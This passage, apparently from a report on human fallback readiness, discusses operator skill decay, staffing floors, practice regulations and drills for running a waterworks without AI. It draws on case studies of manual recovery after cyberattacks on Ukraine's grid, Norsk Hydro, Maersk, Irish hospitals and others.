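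Real forgetting doesn't follow this formula exactly, because the formula eventually falls to zero, while an untrained person with good written instructions will get some things right. Tasks also differ in how soon people notice their mistakes. Steering an aircraft is a continuous movement in which the pilot sees each error at once and corrects it. A restart procedure is a list of separate steps, and an operator who forgets one may not find out until much later. According to the 2025 meta-analysis, some skills may last longer because of the type and complexity of the task, the instructions people receive and occasional chances to perform it. The town would do best to time its own operators on each important task and base the schedule on the essential skill that fades fastest.

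A test of the crew's skills should score their first attempt, because they will get no practice run when the AI fails. Tatel warns that people relearn a skill while researchers are testing it, so an average over several attempts can hide how much they had forgotten.

The schedule also determines how many people are ready at any given time. If the nine operators on the town's on-call list each practise once a year, on dates spread through the year, each is within the 4.1-month limit only about a third of the time. On a typical night, about three of the nine are within the limit, and fewer are available if any of those three don't answer the phone.

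Arthur (2025) found that a little individual practice did much to maintain a team's performance after a break, but a little team practice did not do the same for individual performance. If this also holds for control rooms, the town could keep its operators ready with short sessions for one person at a time, which are much easier to fit around a roster than a full exercise.

### Doctors who used AI for three months

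Most of this research predates modern AI. The best-known study of skill loss from AI is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The AI marks places in the video that look suspicious. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The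 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be much smaller or much larger than the one observed.

These doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. They also kept working unaided, with 648 of the 1,382 examinations in the later period done without AI. If the AI caused the drop, ordinary forgetting can't explain it, because people who do a task every week don't forget it in three months. More plausibly, the doctors changed how they looked at the screen. In a letter responding to the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when AI was helping, which would fit a habit of waiting for the AI's marks.

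But the AI may not have caused the drop. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more were men, which makes them more likely. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the drop. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against blaming AI alone in comments published in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

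There is also some evidence against deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls their results a reassuring sign that doctors can learn from working with AI. Replying to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own study hypothesis-generating, which seems right, and asked for rigorous trials to find out whether the deskilling effect is real.

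Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, accept the drop but object to calling it deskilling. They argue that doctors who no longer have to search every frame may put their attention to better use, for example by exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

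Their argument is reasonable for a hospital, where the AI is usually available and patients may be better off overall. It is less relevant to a staffing floor, which exists for the times when the AI isn't available. At those times operators have to run the plant themselves, and being better at supervising an AI doesn't make up for being worse at that. The recommendation to keep separate records is useful either way, and cheap. A waterworks could log how closely its operators hold the chlorine level during AI-off hours and see within months whether they are getting worse.

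### People who never learned the skill

The pilots and doctors in these studies had all learned their work before automation took it over. Someone who starts at a plant after the AI arrives may never learn to run it. In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring automated systems, and Bainbridge reported a concern that those systems were "riding on their skills". She did not expect later generations of operators to have those skills.

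Casner and colleagues found that thoroughly learned hand-flying skills seem to survive years of little use, but they warn that this may no longer hold if airlines reduce initial training. In colonoscopy, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who learn with AI may never learn to search the way the best doctors do. Budzyń and his co-authors agreed in late 2025 that the effect on less experienced doctors was important and that evidence on it was still scarce.

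Classroom teaching probably won't make up for a lack of practice. Bainbridge argued that people develop a working knowledge of a process only by operating it and seeing what happens, and that if they learn the theory without practical exercises, they don't understand much of it and soon forget the rest.

A refresher course can usually restore the skills of an operator who is out of practice. A newcomer needs the full original training, on equipment that runs without the AI, taught by someone who knows how to operate that equipment. The practice formula doesn't apply to newcomers, because it assumes they once reached 95%.

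The difference is easy to miss because the number of people stays the same. Suppose that all nine people on the town's on-call list learned the work before the AI arrived, and that one retires each year. The town replaces each of them with someone who has only ever supervised the AI. If each veteran is available with probability 0.7, as before, the chance of filling three posts with people who can run the plant changes like this:

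| Years after the first AI-era hire replaces a veteran | Names on the list | Veterans | Chance of filling three posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any retirement | 9 | 9 | 99.6% |
| After 4 retirements | 9 | 5 | 84% |
| After 6 retirements | 9 | 3 | 34% |
| After 7 retirements | 9 | 2 | 0% |

The town's capacity holds up fairly well for four years and then collapses, even though nine people are still on its list. By then the remaining veterans are also the only people who could train the others. If it takes two years to train an operator fully, the town has to start while its capacity still looks comfortable.

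### Who may count towards the floor

Job titles and years of service are poor evidence that a person can take over. Hours spent supervising the AI are also poor evidence, given how the pilots' attention wandered. If the colonoscopy result holds up, even regular work by hand may not be enough when people rely on an AI the rest of the time. The town needs a recent record of the person doing the job with the AI off, including at least one fault they had to diagnose themselves.

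The town should keep that record task by task. An operator who restarted the pumps by hand last month but hasn't set a chlorine dose in a year can count towards the pump post but not the water-quality post. Someone who has supervised the AI for five years without ever running the plant can't fill any of the three posts yet, though they may be able to help by phoning the fire service. The town would have to remove people from the count when their practice lapses and put them back only after a test.

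The cheapest way to keep people on the list may be Bainbridge's suggestion to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. She added that managers who found this laughable would have to provide a simulator. A basic simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Running the real plant by hand also teaches operators its current quirks, including any that the AI has been correcting without their noticing. However, it exposes the town to their mistakes, so they should start on an afternoon when demand is low and the tanks are full.

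## What drills require and reveal

Running the plant by hand for an afternoon keeps operators in practice, but it doesn't show whether any of them would come in at 2 a.m. The town's staffing plan assumes that the phone calls take an hour, that three people reach the plant an hour and a half later, and that they can get in. A drill tests these assumptions. It also shows whether the people who arrive agree on who is in charge and can keep pressure and chlorine within limits until the next shift relieves them.

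One drill is enough to find a locked door, but it gives only a rough measure of how many people will be available. Suppose the plan gives each of the nine people on the list a 70% chance of being available, and only four come. Even if the plan is right, four or fewer will come about one time in ten, so one low turnout is weak evidence that the 70% estimate is wrong. Monthly test calls to all nine would give the town 108 results in a year, enough to estimate availability to within about nine percentage points.

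### Four ways to practise

| Exercise | Cost and risk | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion around a table | A few hours of staff time, no risk to the plant | Gaps in the plan, such as two people who each think the other is in charge |
| Simulator session | An expensive simulator, no risk to the plant | Whether a crew can diagnose dangerous faults and act in time |
| Live partial reversion | Some lost efficiency, with most mistakes confined to one section | Whether people can work the real equipment |
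| Full operation without the automation | The most staff time and lost output, and mistakes can reach customers | Whether the organisation can staff and run the whole operation for days |

A simulator is useful only while it matches the plant. The new US licensing rule for reactors, in *Training, examination, and proficiency program* (eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations), requires simulator models to match the plant's most recent load of fuel. A waterworks would similarly need to update its simulator when it replaces a pump or changes a filter.

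A less obvious weakness of partial reversion is that the AI may compensate for the operators' mistakes. If the town's operators wash filters by hand while the AI keeps running the pumps, a slow wash reduces the flow, the AI speeds up a pump, and the operators never see the drop in pressure they would have caused on their own. The exercise also doesn't show whether three people can do all the jobs at once.

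### What the law requires

US reactor operators have some of the strictest practice rules. Under eCFR's *Licenses*, they must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter to stay active. Before returning to duty, anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under a qualified operator's direction in the post they will fill, including a full plant tour and shift handovers. The standard retraining programme lists 27 operations and faults for operators to practise, where they apply to the plant's design. Operators practise twelve every year, including start-ups, shutdowns and loss of electrical power, and the rest every two years. Plants may replace the list with another NRC-approved programme.

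eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made recent take-offs and landings in the type of aircraft they fly. Pilots may do these in an approved simulator, but a qualified person must fill every crew position, and nobody may use the simulator's controls to skip part of the flight. A pilot whose practice has lapsed must make three more take-offs and landings under supervision, including at least one take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine.

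The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets rules for the grid. Its *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* covers recovery from a blackout using *blackstart* units, which are generators that can start without power from the grid. *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, also known as EOP-008-2, covers the backup control centre. The main intervals are:

| Who or what | Requirement | How often |
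|---|---|---|
| Reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts | Every calendar quarter |
| Reactor operators | Practical operating test | Every year |
| Reactor operators | Complete retraining programme and written exam | Cycle of at most 24 months |
| Airline pilots | Three take-offs and landings | Within the preceding 90 days |
| Grid control-room operators | Training in restoring the grid | Every year |
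| Staff who start blackstart units, and field staff with unusual restoration tasks | At least two hours of training | Every two calendar years |
| Blackstart units | Test start without the grid | Every three calendar years |
| Grid restoration plan | Check by simulation, testing or analysis of real events | Every five years |
| Backup control centre | Test of at least two continuous hours | Every year |

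*Reliability Standard EOP-006-3* requires each regional grid coordinator to hold two restoration drills or simulations a year. The coordinator must ask each operator in the restoration plan to take part at least once every two calendar years.

Calendar periods allow longer gaps than they seem to. A reactor operator could work seven shifts in the first week of January and seven in the last week of June, leaving a gap of more than five months. A field worker who trains in January of one year might not train again until December two years later. Two hours of training in nearly three years seems very little for tasks the standard describes as outside the person's normal work. The 90-day rule for pilots avoids this problem because its period is counted back from the day of each flight. The town's limit of 4.1 months between practice sessions should work the same way.

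A practice rule also has to specify whether the person or the AI was doing the work. The reactor rule counts shifts on which someone "actively" performs an operator's functions. If an AI took over the controls and the operator's function became watching it, seven shifts a quarter might satisfy the rule without giving the operator any practice at running the plant. eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, a rule for charter and commuter flights, is better worded because it counts a captain's take-offs and landings only if the captain was the "sole manipulator of the flight controls". The airline rule has no such phrase. A waterworks could count only the hours in which the operator decided the pump and chlorine settings without the AI.

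The yearly test of a backup control centre is the closest of these requirements to a reversion drill. A grid operator's plan must allow a full switch to the backup within two hours, and the test must measure how long the switch takes. The main and backup centres also must not depend on each other for the functions they need, a legal requirement similar to independent access. But a two-hour test fits within one shift, and the standard doesn't require it to be held at night or unannounced, so a grid operator could pass every year with its best daytime crew.

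US nuclear rules are moving away from fixed intervals. Under Part 53, which is optional according to eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), each plant writes its own programme for keeping operators proficient and the NRC approves it. Operators still take an exam at least every 24 months, and anyone who fails comes off duty until they have retrained and passed. The older rules may change too. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) listed the operator-licence regulations among those under revision, and gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reported that in September the agency proposed a broad overhaul that would apply to existing plants. The seven-shift rule was still in force in August.

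### What failed in Google's exercises

Google runs company-wide exercises in which it deliberately breaks live systems. It excludes some leaders and experts to find out whether everyone else can cope without them. Kripa Krishnan, who managed the programme, described some of the results in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012).

In Google's first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call at the right time. In the next, more than 100 people tried to join, and Google discovered that the line could hold only 40.

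Another exercise simulated a long power cut at a Google data centre. The staff needed a lot of diesel to keep the generators running, but the exercise had cut them off from the managers at headquarters who normally approved such spending. Google had a written procedure for emergency purchases, but the staff didn't know where it was. One employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

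Technical skill had little to do with any of these failures, so a simulator session at a control desk would probably have missed them all. A longer list of people also doesn't help once the conference call's phone line is full. At the town's waterworks, the problem with diesel could arise with chlorine. A night crew could do everything right for two days and then find that only an absent manager can order more.

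Google chose to tell these stories about itself, so they can't show how often such failures happen. But a company has little reason to invent embarrassing stories, and the problems were easy to fix once someone had found them.

### A proposal for 72 hours without AI

An informal 2026 proposal, written for people interested in AI safety, would have organisations prove that they can operate for 72 hours without AI. Its worked example is a chemical plant where an AI chooses settings and sorts alarms, running on top of conventional control and safety systems.

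The plant would decide in advance when to switch the AI off or limit it to giving advice. Triggers would include bad input data, unstable AI behaviour such as settings that swing back and forth, and the plant approaching the limits at which its safety systems would shut it down. People could also act on their own judgement, for example when an operator thinks something is wrong or security staff suspect an intruder.

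The last trigger is valuable because the crew can act without first proving that the AI is faulty. The trigger based on shutdown limits is more doubtful, since the crew would take over when the plant is hardest to control. If the plant has a safe state, stopping it at that point may be safer than taking over.

The proposal also lets operators at the control desk declare an AI emergency without waiting for specialists. The shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off and when to shut the plant down. Security staff contain and investigate the problem but can't veto urgent safety decisions.

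The crew then has a target time for reaching stable manual control. The proposal gives 30 minutes as an example, to be checked in simulations or controlled drills. Each plant would need to set its own target from its time margin. Half an hour may be far too long for one chemical process, while the town's waterworks can allow six hours.

Before the AI returns, engineers find the cause of the failure and check the AI's data and models. At first the AI only gives advice, while operators continue to run the plant and managers watch whether the operators can correctly disagree with it. This gives operators extra practice, as ENEOS's operators got when they entered the AI's recommendations by hand. If an intruder may have tampered with the AI, though, the crew should probably not see its advice until the investigation is over.

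The proposal describes a hypothetical exercise at a distillation column. The crew expects to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes but takes considerably longer. A junior operator realises that they have never run it with the AI off and have only seen this done in training slides. The example plausibly shows how skill loss might appear in a drill, but it isn't evidence that any plant has the problem.

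The proposal does not explain why the test should last 72 hours. Three days is a useful length, though, because it requires more than one crew. The nine people on the town's list can almost always fill one three-person shift, but they can fill two shifts only 73% of the time. A one-night drill would usually miss that shortage. Three days is still far shorter than the weeks or months of isolation that the US and Australian governments want operators to prepare for.

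### Accidents, lost output and flattering results

Live tests can cause accidents. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster began with a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the reactor's cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. A delay left the test to a night shift that had not prepared for it. The operators had disabled safety systems, and they went ahead even though the reactor's power had fallen far below the planned level. The reactor's design flaws made this much more dangerous than they knew.

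A live drill needs firm limits at which it stops, and an examiner who has nothing to gain from finishing it. It also shouldn't include the most dangerous situations. Pilots can practise engine failures in a simulator, and reactor operators who rehearse an emergency at the real control panel may talk through the actions without touching the controls. Grid operators test blackstart units one at a time to avoid blacking out a region for practice.

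These precautions don't remove all the risk, and on a ventilator ward even a small risk may be too much. But if the town's managers think running the plant by hand is too dangerous on a mild day, with full tanks and the AI ready to return, they can't rely on doing it during a storm. They need larger tanks or simpler controls, and it is better to learn that before the AI fails.

The loss of output is probably a weaker objection. ENEOS's AI used about 40% less steam than manual control, so running by hand takes about two-thirds more steam than running with the AI. Running by hand for 72 hours a year would raise the tower's annual steam use by only about 0.5%. At the waterworks, filling three posts for 72 hours takes 216 hours of work, or five to six weeks of one person's time, plus the examiners' time. That is a noticeable cost for a small town, but much less than employing another operator.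 A plant where a small error ruins the product could lose far more.

Critics rightly say that announced drills can overstate turnout. Suppose that with a month's notice, each of the nine people has a 95% chance of coming instead of 70%. The town would then get at least six people in 99.9% of drills but only 73% of real failures. Announced drills can also overstate people's skills, because people study beforehand. The NRC schedules and announces its inspections of operator retraining, which take place every two years, and plants typically repeat the same training and testing activities for different crews in successive weeks. Part 53 prohibits anything that could compromise an exam, but operators who have just taken one may still talk to colleagues who haven't.

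An announced drill is still worth holding. A crew that fails after a month's warning would very likely fail without it, although a pass is weaker evidence of readiness. The town can test simple tasks, such as phone calls, without warning and schedule tests of difficult work in advance. Surprise drills that affect the public can cause problems of their own. In April 2019 the US Army cut the power at Fort Bragg, a large base in North Carolina, without telling residents that it was an exercise, and later apologised.

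Outside examiners also make a flattering result less likely. In 1994 the NRC stopped requiring operators to pass its own retraining exam. Its *Information Notice No. 95-24* (1995) warned plants about deficiencies that NRC inspectors had found in their retraining programmes. This shows that outsiders found problems worth reporting, though not that plants were marking their own staff too generously. Two towns with similar waterworks could examine each other's staff for little more than the cost of travel.

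### A drill for numbers, access and endurance

Once the town has practised the parts separately, it could test them together in a 72-hour drill:

1. Managers give staff a two-month window but not the date. They choose a season of low demand, start with full tanks, and warn the fire service and health department. A standby crew from the next town stays on site.
2. At 2 a.m. the examiner switches off the AI and blocks everything that shares its network, including remote logins, badge readers and online manuals. Doors must still open from the inside. The crew has to manage with backup phones, keys and paper procedures.
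3. The examiner calls everyone on the list and counts only people who are rested and have recent practice for a particular post. Three must be in place within 2.5 hours and supplying safe water within 6, with three others ready for the next shift. The usual leader sits out the first shift, and the examiner notes when everyone names the same person in charge.
4. The crews work twelve-hour shifts for 72 hours. The examiner introduces one fault per shift that is safe to practise live, and records pressure and chlorine throughout.
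5. If either measurement crosses a warning level set well inside the legal limit, the standby crew takes over. The town treats this as a failure of the plan, not as misconduct by the operators.
6. Before the AI returns in advisory mode, managers write a roster for the following week using only the people who came. As a guide, they can use the nuclear rest rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, which normally require 10 hours off between work periods and a 34-hour break in any nine days. Six people working alternate twelve-hour shifts get the shorter breaks, but none of them can take the longer one without leaving a post empty. If only six came, the town has shown that it can last three days, but not nine.

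## Manual recoveries in utilities, factories and hospitals

Some organisations have had to run by hand for much longer than 72 hours because attackers disabled their computers without warning. Investigators and journalists have described these recoveries in detail, but they usually focused more on servers than on staff. Neither Ukraine's electricity distributors nor the companies and hospitals attacked after them seem to have published how many people ran their operations by hand. The accounts are still useful for learning where extra people came from, how they reached the equipment and how much work they got through.

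### Ukraine's substations

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. They did this by opening circuit breakers, the large switches that disconnect power lines, at more than 50 substations, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes operators watching their cursors move across the screen. The attackers had changed the passwords, so the operators couldn't log back in.

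The attackers had also prepared to slow the repair. They ruined the converters that carried commands from the control rooms to the breakers, wiped computers and cut the backup power to a control centre. Fake phone calls flooded at least one call centre, so customers couldn't report that their power was out. This common-cause failure took out the distributors' remote controls, their screens and some of their phones in one afternoon.

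However, the substations still had manual controls from Soviet times, E&E News reported, so crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand. All power was back within three to six hours, according to *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, an analysis by the US cybersecurity training company SANS. One distributor, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations at about 3:30 p.m. and had reconnected all 80,000 affected customers by 6:56 p.m.

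The distributors took far longer to return to normal than to restore power. More than two months later, they were still working the substations by hand because they couldn't operate the breakers remotely. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC), describes them as running in a constrained mode after power returned.

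Restoring power at 50 substations would take roughly six hours for nine two-person crews, or 18 people, if each substation took a crew an hour, including the drive. Keeping one person at each substation day and night would take about 250 employees, at the usual five per post. That figure is probably too high, because the distributors may not have staffed every substation all the time. Still, a utility that can restore power in an evening may have far too few people to run the grid that way until spring.

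Conditions were also favourable, as the day was unusually warm for December, many customers were used to power cuts, and hospitals had their own generators. IEEE Spectrum's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* credits the quick recovery to the grid's fairly limited automation. SANS warned that utilities that rely more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually. Marty Edwards, who led the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier when staff are in one small region than when they are scattered across several states.

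### Aluminium plants with and without their order books

On 19 March 2019, the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro was hit by ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. The company had many different kinds of plant, so its recovery allows a comparison within one company. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* reports that the attack disabled 500 servers and 2,700 PCs. Norsk Hydro then took its whole network offline to stop the spread, which locked out about 35,000 employees. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, its communications chief, Halvor Molland, says most of the company worked for six to eight weeks as if it had thrown out every computer and mobile phone.

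Most factories could keep running at first because their machines weren't directly connected to the office network, but they lost the information about what to make. For example, a plant that presses aluminium into window frames still had its presses but had lost its customer lists and order books.

The effect varied widely between divisions. Eight days after the attack, four of the five had normal output, two of them with more manual work than usual, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27*. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, makes components for customers such as carmakers and builders. It had climbed to 70–80% of capacity, up from the 50% that Reuters' *Hydro products unit running at 50 percent after cyber attack* (2019) reported for 21 March. Its Building Systems unit had only just restarted and was at about 20%. That unit reached 40–50% the next day, according to Hydro's *Update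 on cyber attack March 28*. By early April the division's other three units averaged about 90%, though Hydro said they still relied on many workarounds.

Hydro's updates don't explain why Building Systems did so much worse, but accounts from individual plants suggest some reasons for the differences. The company's hydropower stations escaped the attack because Norwegian rules require their systems to be separate from the company's office network. A plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium ran almost as usual because its sales manager, who distrusted the computers, printed all the orders every Monday and put them in a ring binder. At other plants, people searched through wastepaper baskets for printouts with customer details.

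The damage was worst at Cressona in Pennsylvania, which normally employs 1,180 people. Hydro has more than 50,000 dies, the steel plates that give the metal its shape, and workers relied on software to tell them which one to use. The plant's manager, Michael Hammer, got a call telling him to print as much as possible before the servers went down. Staff then phoned customers and asked them to resend their orders by text or to personal email accounts. Hammer set up old computers from storage to print the orders, and had salespeople in safety gear carry the printouts to the factory floor.

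The salespeople were free to help because their own computers were down. A staffing plan could easily miss this useful source of emergency labour. But the salespeople carried paper and didn't run the presses. At the waterworks, the billing clerks could phone the fire service and write down meter readings, which would free the desk operator to watch the tanks. The town would still need the same number of trained operators for its three posts.

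### Did pensioners save Norsk Hydro?

Norwegian newspapers reported that retired workers had saved Norsk Hydro. Several accounts agree that retirees helped, but they describe different work. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, wrote that retirees who knew the old paper system volunteered to keep production going. BloombergQuint described pensioners printing and sorting orders at Magnor, east of Oslo. Molland told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that some machines were so automated that nobody in the current workforce had ever run them manually, and that retirees came back to offer their expertise.

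None of these accounts gives the number of retirees or the amount of output that depended on them. Briggs's article appeared on the website of Microsoft, which had helped with the recovery, and the story about the machines comes from Hydro's spokesman. Molland's claims were weaker than those in the newspaper headlines. It seems safe to conclude that retirees helped at several plants, but there is no good evidence that the company would have failed without them.

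Even so, the story about the machines should worry anyone setting a minimum staffing level, because only people outside those plants' payrolls had the skill. The town's on-call list would have the same problem once its last veteran retired. Retired operators have no duty to answer the phone, and the town would need them to be healthy, nearby and familiar with equipment that may have changed since they left. It could pay a few of them a retainer and test them like everyone else on the list, but that would only give it time to train their successors.

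Hydro concluded that it had automated some of its factories too much. Molland said that the company had removed "a few too many buttons", and that it made sense to put some manual controls back. The attack cost Hydro more than 800 million Norwegian kroner.

### Maersk's twelve thousand helpers

The Danish shipping company Maersk is the only one of these organisations with a large published headcount. That figure covers the people who rebuilt the computers but excludes those who kept cargo moving. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through the company's network. Adam Banks, a former security chief there, described the recovery in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). His internal team of 2,000 got help from 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM. Sales and support staff learned to set up PCs so that the specialists could do harder work.

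Together they installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to the company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, in iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*. Snabe said the job would normally take six months. Deloitte says one of its joint teams, from Britain, the Netherlands and India, checked more than 1,200 new servers in those ten days. Banks says full recovery took three months.

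Maersk worked by hand and its volume fell by only 20%, Supply Chain Dive reported from the same talk by Snabe. The impact varied widely across the company, and some of its port terminals closed for days. Shipping's built-in delay probably helped, since containers already at sea keep moving for weeks whether or not anyone can take new bookings.

Access was a problem from the first morning. Maersk's phones ran over the failed network, the index to its backups was on an infected server, and the barriers and gates at the Copenhagen office stopped working. Banks had his assistant write phone numbers on a sheet of paper. Staff set up WhatsApp groups within minutes to keep the business going, according to Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*.

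The biggest obstacle was the loss of Active Directory, the system that records who may log in to what. NotPetya destroyed both the main copies and the backups, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPetya Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*. One copy survived because a power cut had taken a server in West Africa offline before the malware could reach it. Many accounts, including *Wired*'s 2018 reconstruction, place this server in Ghana, but Banks and a later Maersk security chief put it in Lagos, Nigeria. *Wired* described an employee from Ghana carrying the drive to Nigeria to hand it to a colleague, which may explain the two versions.

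Wherever the server was, Banks thought its copy of the company's login records saved up to four weeks. Twelve thousand helpers could install computers quickly, but without that copy they would have had to recreate the records from scratch. Maersk had never planned for losing every copy at once, and this one survived by luck, because the electricity had failed where it was kept. The waterworks could keep a copy of its control settings and access lists on a normally unplugged disk at almost no cost.

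Banks gave his figures at a conference eight years after the attack, so they are probably approximate. The article that reports them also lists 65% of Maersk's systems as on the company's premises and 45% as in the cloud, which adds up to 110%.

### Irish hospitals on pen and paper

Factories and shipping lines can delay orders, but some hospital patients can't wait for treatment. On 14 May 2021, ransomware disabled the computers of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health system. The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds* described how health workers lost access to every IT system the HSE provided.

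Ireland's health service, the HSE, had more than 130,000 staff at 4,000 locations, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The cyberattack led 31 of its 54 acute hospitals to cancel services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy. Hospital staff went back to pen and paper, and full recovery took four months, according to a briefing by HHS, the US health department. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, gives a similar figure of 130 days to restore service, compared with an average of 70.

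In an official review that the HSE published in December 2021, the consultancy PwC found that the HSE had no documented plan for recovering from a large ransomware attack, apart from a plan for restoring its login directory. It also found that no single person was responsible for cybersecurity. PwC praised staff for their dedication and ability to improvise. The published summaries don't include the number of extra hours staff worked or how many additional people came in. The total workforce of 130,000 doesn't show how many people the hospitals needed to keep their essential services running.

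An example with invented figures shows why hospitals had to cancel so much even though their staff could still treat patients. Suppose a nurse normally spends a quarter of each shift on records, test results and orders, and that doing this on paper takes twice as long. The time left for patients falls from three-quarters of the shift to half. The hospital would then need 50% more nurses to give the same care, or would have to postpone a third of it. Cancelling planned operations frees nurses for a ventilator ward when no extra nurses are available.

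For some work, extra people would not have helped. Modern radiotherapy machines need a computer to shape and aim the beam, so no number of staff can do the job manually. A hospital has to identify in advance which services have no manual version and arrange for another hospital to provide them. The backup hospital should use separate computers.

Six days after the attack, the criminals gave the HSE the key to unlock its files without receiving a ransom. The recovery still took months and would probably have taken longer without the key, so the 130 days are a poor upper limit for planning how long a hospital might have to run on paper.

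### A brewer and an airport in 2025

A cyberattack on 29 September 2025 disabled the ordering and shipping systems of Asahi, the Japanese brewer, and its staff went back to paper. They took orders by phone and fax and wrote them out by hand, giving priority to a few products such as the company's main beer. Its six breweries in Japan restarted within days, but customers couldn't order beer electronically until December. Asahi's beer sales in October were about 10% lower than a year before, while its soft-drink sales fell by roughly 40%.

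Like Norsk Hydro's extrusion plants, Asahi could make its product but struggled to find out who wanted it. The short list of products made the manual work manageable, because a clerk who handles five products by hand can process many more orders than one who handles several hundred.

Ten days earlier, an attack on Collins Aerospace had disabled check-in software that several European airports shared. Staff at Brussels Airport checked passengers in by hand, and the airport asked airlines to cancel roughly 140 of the 276 departures planned for the following Monday. Heathrow and Berlin lost the same software on the same night. If the three airports had planned to share a reserve of check-in staff, each would have needed the whole reserve at once, like the twenty towns that run the same AI.

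### Comparing the recoveries

| Case | What failed | Who worked by hand | How they reached equipment or each other | Output kept | Time without normal systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian distributors, 2015 | Remote control of over 50 substations | Field crews, number unpublished | Trucks and manual breaker controls | All customers reconnected within about 6 hours | Over 2 months |
| Maersk, 2017 | Most office computers and phones | Existing staff, number unpublished (12,000 others rebuilt computers) | WhatsApp and phone numbers on paper | About 80% of volume | 10 days, with full recovery after 3 months |
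| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Orders, customer lists and email | Plant and office staff plus some retirees, number unpublished | Texts, personal email and printed orders | Near normal in four divisions, 50% at first in the fifth | 6 to 8 weeks in most of the company |
| Irish health service, 2021 | All centrally provided IT | Existing staff, number of extra people unpublished | Pen and paper | 31 of 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services | About 4 months |
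| Asahi, 2025 | Ordering and shipping | Existing staff, number unpublished | Phone, fax and handwritten orders | About 90% of beer sales in October | About 2 months |
| Brussels Airport, 2025 | Shared check-in software | Airline and airport staff, number unpublished | Manual check-in at the desks | About half of departures on the worst day | Several days |

The output figures aren't directly comparable. A brewery at 90% of its usual output loses some sales, but a hospital at 90% may have turned away someone who needed an operation.

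Outsiders did very little of the skilled operating work in these cases. Ukrainian field crews closed their own breakers, and Irish nurses treated their own patients. Maersk's 10,000 consultants rebuilt computers, which is similar work in every company. The main exception was Norsk Hydro's retired employees. A town could therefore reasonably expect a contractor to repair its network within days, but it should not count the contractor's staff towards its posts for pumps, filters or water quality unless they have practised at its plant.

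Equipment that people can work by hand made the biggest difference in Ukraine, and some American utilities are trying to preserve it. Kauffman reports in *The ‘MacGyver Project’* that they are preparing to operate the grid without its digital systems and are keeping physical switch handles so they can. In 2015, three grid security specialists, Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman, argued for going further. They recalled Fred, a utility worker who slept at the substation and changed a setting whenever someone told him to. They suggested that the most important parts of the grid might again need workers like him, or controls that nobody can reach from outside.

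Cris Thomas, a security specialist at the software company Tenable, called it "a step backward" to pursue manual operation at the expense of better cyberdefences. He has a point, since a utility that spends its whole budget on manual controls will have more attacks to recover from. But stronger defences against intruders don't help when the AI itself makes the mistake. In that case, Fred could still change a setting if someone knew what to tell him.

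Paper records were about as valuable as manual controls, and much cheaper. The ring binder at Lichtervelde was up to a week out of date, which was good enough for aluminium orders but would be useless for tank levels at a waterworks. The town could print a page every hour listing the tank levels, pump settings, valve positions, chlorine doses and any job the AI has started but not finished. The on-call crew could read the latest page on arrival, which might shorten the hour they need to work out what state the plant is in.

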